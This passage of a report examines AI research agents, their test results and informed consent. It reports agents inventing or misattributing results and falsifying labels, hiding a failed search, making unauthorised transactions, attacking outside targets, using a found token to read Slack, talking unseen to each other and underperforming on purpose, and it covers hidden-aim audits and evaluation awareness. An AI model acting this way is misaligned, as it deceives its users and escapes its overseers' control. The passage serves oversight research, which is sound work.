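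The developers can fairly point to these warnings, but a general warning does little to help a user. She could read the paper twice, check its reasoning and still miss the invented dataset. She would need to be told to check which file the code loaded.

### Whether newer agents do better

Luo and colleagues tested systems from 2025. In *Into the Unknown*, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open research problems to each of nine more recent agents. GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine, also judged the 135 resulting papers and passed only 21 on integrity. According to Inc. Russia, GPT-6 Astra wrote 11 of those 21, GPT-5.6 Sol six, Claude Opus 5.5 four and the other six agents none.

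Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had a model from another company judge 30 of the papers again. It ranked the agents in the same order when they were grouped by developer, but passed twice as many papers. The sample is small, but it suggests that the pass rate depends heavily on which model judges. The newest models probably do better, though the evidence would be more convincing if the judge came from a developer whose agents were not being compared.

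They also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A user who searched the files for such a number would find it and might not check where it came from. In their data, a simple search of this kind accepted 87 to 95 per cent of the misattributed numbers.

Agents can also report their own mistakes. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a study of 936 research agents that routinely corrected their preliminary claims in shared chat rooms. One retracted its headline result before publication. AI reviewers that read only the text still missed flaws that running the code and data exposed.

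### Why a test score may not describe the agent a person meets

A scientist who can't inspect everything an agent does may instead choose an agent by its published test results. Those results describe the model, tools and instructions as they were when the agent was tested.

An agent's instructions can greatly affect how often it does things its user did not intend. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in simulated workplaces, with and without a policy that tells the model when to stop and ask for the user's approval. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, caused an unintended outcome such as a data leak in 18.8 per cent of cases without the policy and 8 per cent with it. Its rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38 to 7.4 per cent. Astra's overall rate of unintended outcomes hardly changed, from 3.4 to 3 per cent. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, so the figures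 are not everyday rates. But an operator who builds an agent on Sol and leaves out the policy may be running an agent that behaves quite differently from OpenAI's own product.

Tools can also fail without the user noticing. In another test, OpenAI gave the model a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool did not work. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol failed to mention the failure in its final answer ten times as often as Astra. A user reading such an answer could reasonably assume that the agent had searched the web.

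The model may also change. When Luo and colleagues set up The AI Scientist v2, they had to replace Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that wrote its code, because Anthropic had retired it. They used OpenAI's o3-mini and said so in their paper. An operator could make the same replacement without telling anyone, and the agent would keep its name and email address. A model can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI notes that the scores it gives for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the scores it published at launch.

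Published results can also change. Nineteen days after releasing the system card, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. Anyone who had relied on the original scores would have had to check again to learn of the correction.

### When the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make the model's behaviour in tests unrepresentative of its behaviour in ordinary use. Developers usually look for it in the model's written reasoning, but a model could recognise a test without writing this down, so the measured rates may be too low.

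Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. At a very high reasoning setting, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. The figure for Astra rose to 50.6 per cent at the maximum setting. Astra rarely misbehaved in the tests, but Apollo concluded that this was not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of being evaluated and the testing time was so short.

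After cases such as its own agent's attack on myNetwork, the UK AI Security Institute built a simulation in which a difficult cybersecurity exercise seems to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. It also frequently considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws that revealed the simulation.

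If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the situation is not real, the test makes it look more dangerous than it would be in use. The institute had not determined whether this was so and was running further experiments. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test looks safer than it would be in use. A buyer who sees only the score cannot tell whether it overstates the danger, understates it or does neither.

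OpenAI tried to avoid the problem by having Astra and Sol each produce a new response to 54,218 real coding tasks that its staff had already given to its models. Astra mentioned being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of these, Sol in 2.8 per cent, and the models in the original conversations in 0.76 per cent. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol 73. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had mentioned an evaluation, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is fairly good evidence that Astra's improvement was not simply a response to being tested, at least on coding tasks inside OpenAI.

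### Searching a model for a hidden aim

A user might read every log and still not know how an agent would tend to behave in situations that have not yet come up. To study whether outsiders could find this out, researchers have begun training models to have a secret aim and asking auditors to discover it.

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model with the help of a *reward model*, a second model that scores its answers in place of a human judge. Reward models have flaws that the model being trained can exploit. The researchers wrote documents describing 52 supposed flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate, and trained a model on these documents. They then rewarded it for exploiting some of the flaws. It began to exploit others without being rewarded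 for them, so it seemed to have acquired a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

Four teams looked for the aim without knowing what it was or how the researchers had trained the model. The three teams with access to the model's internal numbers and training data all found it. They used prompts designed to trip the model up, searches of the training data, and a technique that breaks the model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the aim.

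Only one team was in that position, so skill or luck could explain its failure. Still, an operator who rents a model from a large company has the same access as the fourth team and probably much less expertise. The postdoc, who can only write to the agent, has even less access.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) later built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it would not admit to when asked, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent did best with tools that only sent the models prompts, so access to the models' internals was less of an advantage than Anthropic's game might suggest. Models that had learned their behaviour from written documents were also easier to expose than those trained on example conversations. The model in Anthropic's game had learned about the flaws from documents, so it may have been one of the easier cases.

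In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team took five models and trained some of them to deliberately underperform on tests. A second team could not reliably tell which models these were. Further training on correct answers brought out the hidden ability, but it also improved some of the ordinary models.

In all three studies, researchers planted the behaviour and knew what there was to find. Nobody knows whether a model has developed an aim during ordinary training, so an audit that finds nothing may be correct or may have missed it. The training data may contain no document that describes such an aim, and what looks like an aim may be a collection of habits that resembles one in certain situations. It might also be easier to find than a planted aim, since nobody has deliberately trained the model to conceal it. Success in these games therefore shows that some methods can work,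 but does not provide a success rate that an auditor could apply to a commercial model.

Behaviour that nobody is known to have planted is harder to interpret, as one of Apollo's findings shows. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a person or failed to correct them. It falsified nothing in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare. Explaining the consequences evidently made a difference, but this doesn't show what aim, if any, was behind the false labels.

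### Sincere but incomplete disclosure

OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had been communicating with one another without its staff knowing. A consultancy that rents a model has less access to its agents than OpenAI had, so it can also miss such behaviour, and can tell people everything it knows while omitting the information they need most.

In one task that OpenAI replayed, a user asked Astra to find out why some notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a secret access token in the settings of a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system. An employer could sincerely have told staff that the agent "investigates faults in our notifications", and the people whose messages it read would still have had no warning.

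A sincere disclosure can also be false. Suppose the postdoc gives her sequences to a colleague's laboratory, whose agent analyses them. The agent writes in its report that it used all of her data, but it used only a tenth to save time. The colleague believes the report and tells her that all of her data was used, so she is about to base her next experiment on a result that her data may not support.

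The colleague is still partly responsible, because the log was available to read. A more useful statement would tell her what he had checked: "We ran this version of the agent on 3 September. One of us confirmed which files it loaded. Nobody has read the rest of the log." She could then ask for the log or repeat the analysis herself. If the laboratory later reruns the work with a new model, it has to check again, because the old statement describes a different agent.

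Laboratories have some reason not to read their logs, because they will find problems and have to disclose them. A laboratory that never opens its logs can truthfully say that it knows of no problems. The postdoc should therefore give little weight to "we are not aware of any problems" until she has asked what the laboratory did to look for them.

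## What informed consent requires when an agent is involved

The postdoc could validly agree to share her sequences even though nobody can tell her everything about the agent. Patients agree to operations whose results no surgeon can predict, and their consent is valid as long as the surgeon was honest about the uncertainty. *Informed consent* is agreement that a competent person gives freely after being told the material facts and understanding them. A fact is material if it could reasonably change the person's decision.

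### The elements of consent

Most accounts of informed consent start from the Belmont Report, which a US national commission published in 1979 to guide research on people. The report (available from the US health department as *Read the Belmont Report*) divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It treats competence as part of comprehension, though other writers often list it separately.

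The commission was dissatisfied with the usual standards for how much to disclose. Researchers can't rely on what doctors customarily tell patients, because research happens where no common understanding exists yet. Telling volunteers only what a reasonable patient would want to know may also be too little, since they take on risks they have no need to take. The commission suggested asking what a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know. The postdoc is much like such a volunteer, because she can do her own analysis and the drug company wants her files more than she wants its help.

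The later US regulations (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019) refer to a "reasonable person" instead. They require the researcher to begin with the main reasons for and against taking part, and to do more than list isolated facts. An operator who tried to satisfy the duty to inform by linking to a developer's 200-page system card would meet neither requirement.

The Belmont Report makes the investigator responsible for checking that people have understood, and the duty grows with the risk. The next section covers ways to check.

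An agreement is voluntary if nobody obtained it by threatening harm (coercion) or offering an excessive or improper reward (undue influence). An offer that most people could easily refuse may unduly influence someone vulnerable. For example, a postdoc whose contract ends in a month might find it hard to turn down free analysis. Pressure can also come from what agents have done to other people. A maintainer who has read MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh might accept an agent's code to avoid the same treatment. This is not coercion as defined here, because nobody has threatened him, but his choice is not entirely free.

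Competence is the ability to make the decision at all, which young children and some seriously ill people lack. A doctor can usually judge it in conversation, but an operator whose agent writes to thousands of strangers cannot. This matters when the agent writes to volunteer programmers, because some of them are teenagers.

### When researchers may withhold facts or mislead

The encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* explains that under both legal doctrines it discusses, battery and negligence, consent is invalid if someone withheld information that might be material. US research rules allow some experiments that deceive their subjects, although this standard seems to rule out all of them.

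The Belmont Report accepts incomplete disclosure only if the research requires it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is an adequate plan to inform participants afterwards where appropriate. Under the report, researchers must always answer direct questions about the research truthfully, and they should take care to distinguish disclosure that would destroy a study from disclosure that would merely inconvenience them.

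Under the regulations, an ethics board may waive consent, or drop parts of it, if the risk is minimal, the research could not practicably go ahead otherwise, and doing so will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare. Subjects must also receive further information afterwards whenever appropriate. If the board drops only parts of consent, researchers must still tell people what a reasonable person would want to know. On a strict reading, hiding such a fact therefore requires a full waiver.

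Some harmless behavioural studies, such as those using puzzles or online games, are exempt from these requirements. If the study deceives people about its nature or purpose, the exemption applies only if they agreed beforehand to be unaware or misled, according to the text reproduced in MRDC's *Exemptions 45 CFR 46 104*. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, reasoned in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) that the risk is low and that asking for agreement in advance respects people's autonomy. People can therefore consent to deception without knowing what it will be.

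Universities add their own rules. The University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance* forbids deception about significant aspects of a study that would affect people's willingness to take part. Brigham Young University's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* requires investigators to show that alternatives are inadequate.

*Debriefing* means telling participants afterwards what the researchers hid and why. It corrects false beliefs, gives the researchers a chance to notice distress, and may let participants withdraw their data. It cannot give them back the choice of whether to take part, so the rules also require the other conditions.

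### The Zurich experiment

People on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to write replies there for four months. The Decoder reports that the researchers posted 1,783 comments and that replies tailored to the individual succeeded most often, 18 per cent of the time.

According to the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*), one language model guessed a poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, and the model that wrote the reply received these guesses. The researchers say they read every comment to make sure it was not harmful. The comments nevertheless came from invented people, including a man who had survived statutory rape at 15, a trauma counsellor, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum bans undisclosed AI content.

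A university ethics committee approved a plan in which the AI would argue from people's values. According to the moderators, the researchers switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the researchers also did not follow recommendations from the committee. A university spokesperson, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, said the committee's assessments were not legally binding.

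The researchers told the moderators about the study in March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to oppose publication, apologise publicly, review how the study was approved, and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. The university formally warned the principal investigator and promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities before experiments. But it defended publication, saying the insights were important and the risks minimal.

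The moderators informed the forum in late April. Within days, the university said the researchers had decided not to publish. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* quotes a public reply in which the researchers acknowledged that the lack of prior consent might make some people uncomfortable. Reddit said it was preparing formal legal demands.

### Would disclosure have ruined the study?

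The researchers told the moderators that disclosing the AI would have made the study "unfeasible". They were right about one kind of disclosure, a label on each comment, because they wanted to know how well an AI persuades people who think they are talking to a person.

The researchers could instead have asked regular posters to volunteer, and told them that some replies over the next few months might come from an AI and might mislead them. Volunteers would probably have been more suspicious than usual. But if the researchers had mixed in replies written by people, the suspicion would have applied to both kinds of reply, and they could still have compared the two. They could have used a private copy of the forum so that only volunteers saw the false stories. This would have made the study less realistic, which is a real drawback, but they could still have done it.

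The Zurich researchers could also have studied persuasion without deceiving people in live discussions. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness on material from the same forum, and the moderators say it used a downloaded copy. Such a test cannot show whether the original poster would have changed her mind, so it would not have fully replaced the Zurich experiment.

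The moderators say they would have refused permission. Their refusal would have made this version of the study impossible, but only because the people responsible for the forum did not want it. If researchers could skip consent whenever they expected a refusal, asking for it would be pointless. Users had also posted under a rule against undisclosed AI, and the moderators had not made an exception. That rule applied even if one thinks a few volunteer moderators should not be able to veto research on behalf of every user.

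The need to hide the AI also doesn't explain the invented rape survivor or the guesses about people's ethnicity. The original plan to argue from values shows that the researchers had once thought a study without personalisation worth doing. The US rules do not govern a Swiss university, but they are a useful yardstick:

| Condition in the US rules | The Zurich experiment |
|---|---|
| Risk is no more than minimal | The university said so, but the researchers could not see how a reader who had suffered abuse would take a false story about it |
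| Research is not practicable otherwise | True of labelling each comment, not shown for advance agreement |
| Rights and welfare do not suffer | Hard to defend, given the forum's rule and the personal profiles |
| People receive information afterwards | The researchers told the moderators, who told the forum about a month later |

The researchers argued that their work could help online communities protect users from more malicious uses of AI, and someone who runs a propaganda campaign will not ask for consent. This is a reason to study undisclosed persuasion, but it doesn't show that the study needed subjects who had never agreed to take part.

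### Telling people about the AI but not its strategy

Another Zurich experiment, from a different university, concealed much less. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat with a bot called Day, typically for several weeks. The consent form said that Day was an AI that mimicked human behaviour and that others might analyse the conversations, but it did not say that Day was following a strategy.

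Day had two modes. In "vertical" mode it dug into a topic and persisted when the person tried to avoid it. In "horizontal" mode it followed the person's cues, got "bored" and changed the subject. The researchers switched the mode on fixed dates, so 18 participants experienced both. Before each session, a second model read the person's whole chat history and wrote a psychological profile, advice on how to talk to them, and goals for the next conversation, such as understanding the roots of a participant's guilt.

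In a 40-minute interview afterwards, participants went through their own chats, then read excerpts from other people's, and finally saw Day's strategy, profile, memories and goals. This order let the researchers record what participants believed before that information could change their account.

Before the reveal, half of the 22 participants felt that Day sometimes had its own agenda, mostly because it asked so many questions, and 16 noticed it adjusting to their feedback. The reveal changed how all 22 saw their conversations. "I had no clue Day would have conversational goals," said one. Another had thought Day had learned not to probe her feelings, but the mode she was using never probed anyone's feelings. Eleven became more critical of what they had taken for learning, although 16 still credited Day with responding to them.

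Participants disagreed about whether they had needed to know. One concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". Another said you don't need to understand a vacuum cleaner to use it, and a third preferred not to know because knowing would make him keep looking for "hooks". Twelve wanted controls, such as a way to tell Day to stop probing when they were tired.

The sample was small, young and educated, and participants described their earlier beliefs from memory. But the study gives direct evidence that people can know they are talking to an AI, spend hours with it (3.4 on average), and still misunderstand what it is trying to do. The postdoc could make the same mistake even after the agent honestly disclosed that it was an AI.

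Yun and colleagues treated their participants far better than the Reddit users were treated. The participants had agreed to talk to an AI, could stop at any time, were shown what the researchers had hidden, and could withdraw their data. But their consent was still open to criticism. Some people told the AI, Day, about bullying or a mother's cancer without knowing that it was building a profile of them. A few might have declined if they had known, which would be a problem under the University of Maine's rule. Day also had instructions to present itself as human, and when a participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, it replied that it was not an AI. This probably did little harm because she already knew the truth, but it seems to conflict with the rule about answering direct questions.

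### Who is owed consent outside research

The drug company is studying bacteria, not the postdoc, so she is not a research subject. The Belmont Report defines research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to general knowledge. An operator who sends out agents to see how scientists react is much closer to doing research on people. MJ Rathbun's operator called the agent a social experiment, which arguably made Shambaugh one of its subjects, though nobody had asked for his consent. The US regulations mainly cover research that the government conducts or funds, so they probably would not apply to a hobbyist. The Belmont commission declined to set policy for social experimentation and left that to a later body.

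*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) examines people who affect AI systems, or are affected by them, without having a direct relationship with them. Drawing on earlier theory and 12 interviews, it describes a ladder with three rungs, each of which requires the one below it: being informed, consenting, and having some power over the outcome. People who deal with agents get stuck at different rungs.

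The scientist who receives an agent's email mostly lacks information. Once she has it, she can refuse by deleting the message, so the operator owes her notice at first contact and needs her consent only when she is about to hand something over. Even then, her consent may not be enough, because she cannot give permission on behalf of co-authors who helped produce the sequences or patients who agreed only to academic use of their samples.

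A maintainer has to spend time reading submitted code before he can judge it and refuse it. He can't consent to each submission in advance, but his project can publish a policy. An agent can read that policy before it submits anything, and should treat a ban as a refusal already given. The same goes for a forum's rules.

A worker hired by an agent has agreed to do a task for money, but that doesn't mean she has agreed to its purpose. A person paid to photograph a building might refuse if she knew that the client was planning a burglary. Before accepting, the worker needs to know who the agent is acting for and what the task is for. She should also be able to stop when the purpose changes and still be paid for what she has done, because otherwise she would have a reason to continue just to avoid losing that money.

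An employee whose manager tells her to use agents may be well informed but still unable to refuse. The Belmont Report warns about pressure from people in authority, especially where they can impose sanctions. A consent form would do little to make her agreement voluntary. Her employer would do better to give her notice of what the agent records about her work, time to check its output, and a way to object to a particular use without harming her career. It should also not blame her for faults it gave her no time to find.

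### How much to ask for

Full research consent for every contact would be unworkable. Asking for consent is itself a contact, so an agent that needed consent before emailing someone could not email them to ask for it. A maintainer who receives forty proposals a week does not want a consent form with each one, and people who see too many forms stop reading them. Ajmani and colleagues note that broad terms of service already fail to produce meaningful consent, though they are often the only way to ask people at scale.

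Notice alone can leave people with no choice. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) examines AI systems in sub-Saharan Africa that make diagnoses without requiring a clinician's review, and proposes "agent-aware informed consent". A patient would learn, in plain words and her own language, that a computer system had analysed her data, that it relies on patterns learned from data and not on a clinician's judgement of her case, and that she can ask for a human review. Every system would also need a way for a person to stop its output before anyone acted on it.

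One of Brown and Yamoah's examples is software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania. Its main selling point is that it works where there is no trained reader. Suppose a clinic there tells a patient that software read her scan. If the nearest radiologist is a day's travel away, she can't do much with that information. This is why Brown and Yamoah pair disclosure with an override, though the shortage of trained readers that makes the software attractive also makes the override hard to provide. They describe their principles as untested hypotheses.

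The postdoc can refuse more easily than the patient, because she would lose only a free analysis. For contacts like hers, a sensible rule is to give notice every time and ask for explicit agreement before the person gives up something she can't easily get back, such as unpublished data, a day's work or her name on a document. A short answer to a technical question needs only notice. Some conversations will be borderline, such as one that starts with a technical question and ends with her best idea. An operator can handle those by having the agent ask before it passes anything on.

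### What should reopen consent

An agent can change after someone has agreed to deal with it. The US Code of Federal Regulations addresses a similar problem by requiring researchers, where appropriate, to promise to tell subjects about any significant new findings that may affect their willingness to continue. For an agent, the equivalent is any change that might lead a reasonable person to reconsider dealing with it.

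Suppose the postdoc agrees in September and shares her files, and in October the consultancy installs a more capable model. She has no reason to care if the new model only writes better prose, but if it can design the follow-up experiments she was planning for next year, sharing her data now means helping a competitor.

New tools matter even if the model stays the same. An agent that could only read a researcher's files can do much more harm once it can also email her co-authors or upload files to other services.

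The consultancy might also take on a *new principal*, perhaps a rival laboratory, and use the same agent and mailbox for both. The postdoc agreed to help the drug company, and that consent does not cover clients the consultancy takes on later.

A *new use of data* is the easiest change to miss, because nothing about the agent looks different. The drug company might decide to train a model on her sequences or include them in a patent application. The disputes over Navier–Stokes and the enzymes show how much researchers care about such uses. US rules for *broad consent*, which lets researchers store identifiable data for later studies, require franker disclosure than most privacy settings provide. Unless people will receive details of each later study, the researcher must tell them that they won't receive these details and that they might have refused some of the studies.

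If the operator asked for consent again after every software update, the postdoc would soon approve everything without reading it. Minor changes can go in a public log. For major ones, the operator should stop using her material until she answers, and should not treat silence as consent. The operator also needs to tell her what refusing can still achieve. The consultancy can delete her files, but it cannot undo what it has learned from them and may not be able to remove their influence from a trained model.

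### A notice for the postdoc

The consultancy could put this at the top of Dana Reeve's email, with the real names filled in:

> An AI agent called Dana Reeve wrote this email, and no person checked it. X Ltd, a two-person consultancy, runs the agent for Y Pharma, which wants to know which resistance genes are spreading and may use the results in products and patents. We told the agent to collect unpublished sequencing data and offer a free analysis in return. It can open and run code on every file you share, and it can send emails. We checked its analysis of three public datasets. We have not tested whether it notices differences between sequencing machines, and it may do things we did not intend. You can ignore this email, and the agent will not write again. If you are interested, please contact Maria Holt, a person at X Ltd, before sending files. She will tell you who will keep your files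 and for how long, and ask for your agreement. We will ask again before we change the agent in a way that could affect your decision, share your files with another client or use them for another purpose.

The table compares the notice with the four facts from the start of this report.

| Fact | What the notice tells her | What the sender may not know |
|---|---|---|
| That it is an AI | An AI wrote the email under an invented name | Whether the agent has also written to her as someone else |
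| Whom it acts for | The consultancy and the drug company | Whether the drug company has a partner behind it, or an outsider has persuaded the agent to obey him |
| What it can do | Its access, one test and one gap in testing | Abilities that nobody has tested, or that the developer has changed |
| What it aims at | The instruction, including the reason for the free analysis | How the model will interpret the instruction when it meets an obstacle |

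In the notice, the consultancy admits what it has not tested. Knowing this, the postdoc may decide to send one dataset instead of the whole folder, or to put copies where the agent can't reach anything else.

The consultancy will probably get fewer replies because of the notice. But the people who decline because of it would also have refused a vaguer letter if they had known what it was for, so the consultancy has no claim to their data.

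## How to test whether a person understands an agent

Suppose the postdoc replies to the consultancy's notice with "Happy to take part." Maria Holt, who has to ask for her agreement, can't tell from this whether the postdoc understood the line about patents or stopped reading at "free analysis". The postdoc has a similar problem with the colleague whose laboratory used an agent to analyse her sequences. He approved the agent's report, but she doesn't know whether he understood it.

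A person can understand an agent without knowing how a language model works inside. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a refrigerator, whose owner can have a good mental model of the controls without understanding the cooling cycle, as long as she can work out what would happen if she changed a setting. Similarly, a person who understands an agent should be able to say what it did, what it would do if the task changed, where it is likely to fail and whom it works for.

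### Approval and activity

In many agent products, oversight means approving or rejecting what the agent proposes. Lumbroso observes that someone who understands nothing can pass such a step. Several coding agents, for example, ask users to allow or deny commands whose consequences they can't realistically work out in the time they have. Lumbroso defines a rubber stamp as an approval that the person would have given whatever the content. A one-word approval can also follow careful thought, so the word alone doesn't show whether it was a rubber stamp. Testing for that would require changing the content and seeing whether the answer changes.

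Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues ran an experiment much like this in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). They gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short programming tasks each and an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct. In two it failed the automatic checks that participants had to run, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the other two it had a *silent defect*, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

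One silent defect was in a function that added up members' charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a balance above zero and known that something was wrong. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the defect.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39 per cent. The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight, and on these tasks the three came apart:

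| Kind of oversight | How the researchers measured it | Result on silent-defect tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived: how well people think they checked | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness, from 1 to 5 | Confidence of 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 failed attempts |
| Behavioural: what people visibly do to check | Code inspection, tests, questions to the agent | Some checking beyond the compulsory step in 65 of 71 attempts |
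| Effective: whether the checking found and dealt with the fault | Whether the participant fixed the defect | 28 of 71 attempts |

Nearly all participants did enough checking to look diligent to a supervisor who counted actions, but in 23 attempts the extra checking was generic, such as asking the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. In 35 attempts participants produced output that exposed the defect. In five of those they did not realise what the output meant, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. One participant said of the tests and the compulsory check that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

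Typing was a poor sign of diligence too. In successful attempts, participants spent 62 per cent of the time not typing, compared with 43 per cent in failed ones, perhaps because they had stopped to read and think. Successful attempts also took nearly twice as long (10.8 minutes against 5.8), although participants may have spent some of that time repairing the defect after finding it.

### Confidence

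Participants were almost as confident when they had missed a silent defect as when they had fixed it. In the first round of three tasks, their average confidence rating was 4.12 after a miss and 4.30 after a success. The researchers then showed them how their solutions had performed. The success rate rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, but average confidence barely changed.

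Ratings of thoroughness were slightly more useful. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. The ratings did not show which people were more thorough, since two equally thorough people can rate themselves differently. So a reviewer might use her ratings to decide which of her own reviews to repeat, but her employer could not use them to compare her with a colleague.

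Beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so a laboratory shouldn't assume that the people who use agents most are its best reviewers.

The tasks were short, the researchers chose the defects, and success ranged from 8 per cent on one defect to 75 per cent on the refunds, so the 39 per cent is not a general rate at which people catch an agent's mistakes. The lack of a link between confidence and success is the more useful result, because a supervisor can rely on confidence only if it is linked to success.

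People can also be wrong about whether a tool saves them time. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20 per cent, but the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI.

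That result is now out of date as a measure of AI tools. METR, which ran the trial, began a follow-up in August 2025. It estimated that ten of the original developers took 18 per cent less time with AI and that 47 new ones took 4 per cent less, though neither estimate rules out that AI made no difference (METR, 2026). METR thinks the real gains are probably larger, because 30 to 50 per cent of developers said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid doing them without AI. It calls the data only very weak evidence of the size of the gain.

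People's impressions have meanwhile become more optimistic. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. They may have learned from the earlier trial to distrust their impressions, or they may be overcorrecting. The developers in that trial could have checked their belief about speed by timing their work. Nobody can measure a person's understanding of an agent's work that directly, so somebody has to test it.

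### Explaining the work back

An examiner can ask the person to explain what the agent produced, without AI help. Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) did this in *Explain Your Code* with 247 students on an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. The students could use AI to write their programs. Each then sat in a recorded room for up to 16 minutes and typed answers to three questions about particular lines of their own code. An AI examiner asked the questions and adjusted their difficulty based on the answers. A second AI model graded the transcript without direct access to the code, and a third graded the code without seeing the exam.

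The exam scores had essentially no correlation with code quality (−0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1) and a moderate correlation with the students' average grades (0.42). So an examiner who saw only a good program would have learned almost nothing about how well the student could explain it. This problem is older than AI assistants. Sarne and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the automatic tests struggled to explain them.

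The exam may partly measure how well a student writes under time pressure, which would also produce a correlation with grades. Sarne and colleagues say they have not yet compared the AI's marks with those of human examiners.

The obvious way to cheat is to ask the agent for an explanation beforehand and memorise it. Staff on the Bar-Ilan course removed topics that students could answer from the assignment instructions alone, and the examiner based follow-up questions on what the student had just said. Engelhardt (2026), in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, proposes using a program to strip the comments from AI-assisted code before physics students defend it, so that they can't read out the agent's notes. Examiners can also ask what would happen if two lines were swapped, which a memorised summary rarely covers.

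Someone who gives a clear, sincere explanation of something that did not happen is harder to catch. The postdoc's colleague might explain perfectly how the agent analysed all of the postdoc's data, when it had used only a tenth. The examiner would mark him highly unless she had looked at the log herself. She should therefore ask, "Which files did it load, and how do you know?" If he answers that he read it in the agent's report, he understands only the report, not what the agent did. Luo and colleagues tested research agents that left changes of dataset out of their papers, and an examiner who skipped this question would have missed those changes.

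### Predicting what the agent will do

Someone who understands an agent should be able to predict how it would respond to a different task. Lumbroso proposes a test of this kind for the written records that agents leave of their decisions. In his example, the record contains the agent's recommended way of keeping users of a mobile app logged in and what would reverse that choice. A second person, who sees only the record, predicts what the agent would choose if a security review required the power to end a session at once, and what it would choose if the app's colour scheme changed. Only the security requirement should change the choice. The tester then gives the same model the original task with and without each change, and compares its choices with the predictions.

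An agent could learn to write reasons that sound good but don't help anyone predict its behavior. Such reasons are likely to fail the test, because the agent has no information about which change the tester will pick. A failed prediction may also come from missing context or from a model that varies between runs, so Lumbroso treats it as a reason to investigate rather than a verdict.

A laboratory can use the same procedure on a person. The colleague could say, as a probability, how likely the agent is to do certain things with a new batch of sequences. The examiner can then run the agent and calculate his *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

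Brier score = mean of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better.

| The agent will ... | Forecast | Outcome | (Forecast − outcome)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| report two mislabelled samples | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| ask before deleting a file | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| use all the sequences | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| email a co-author | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

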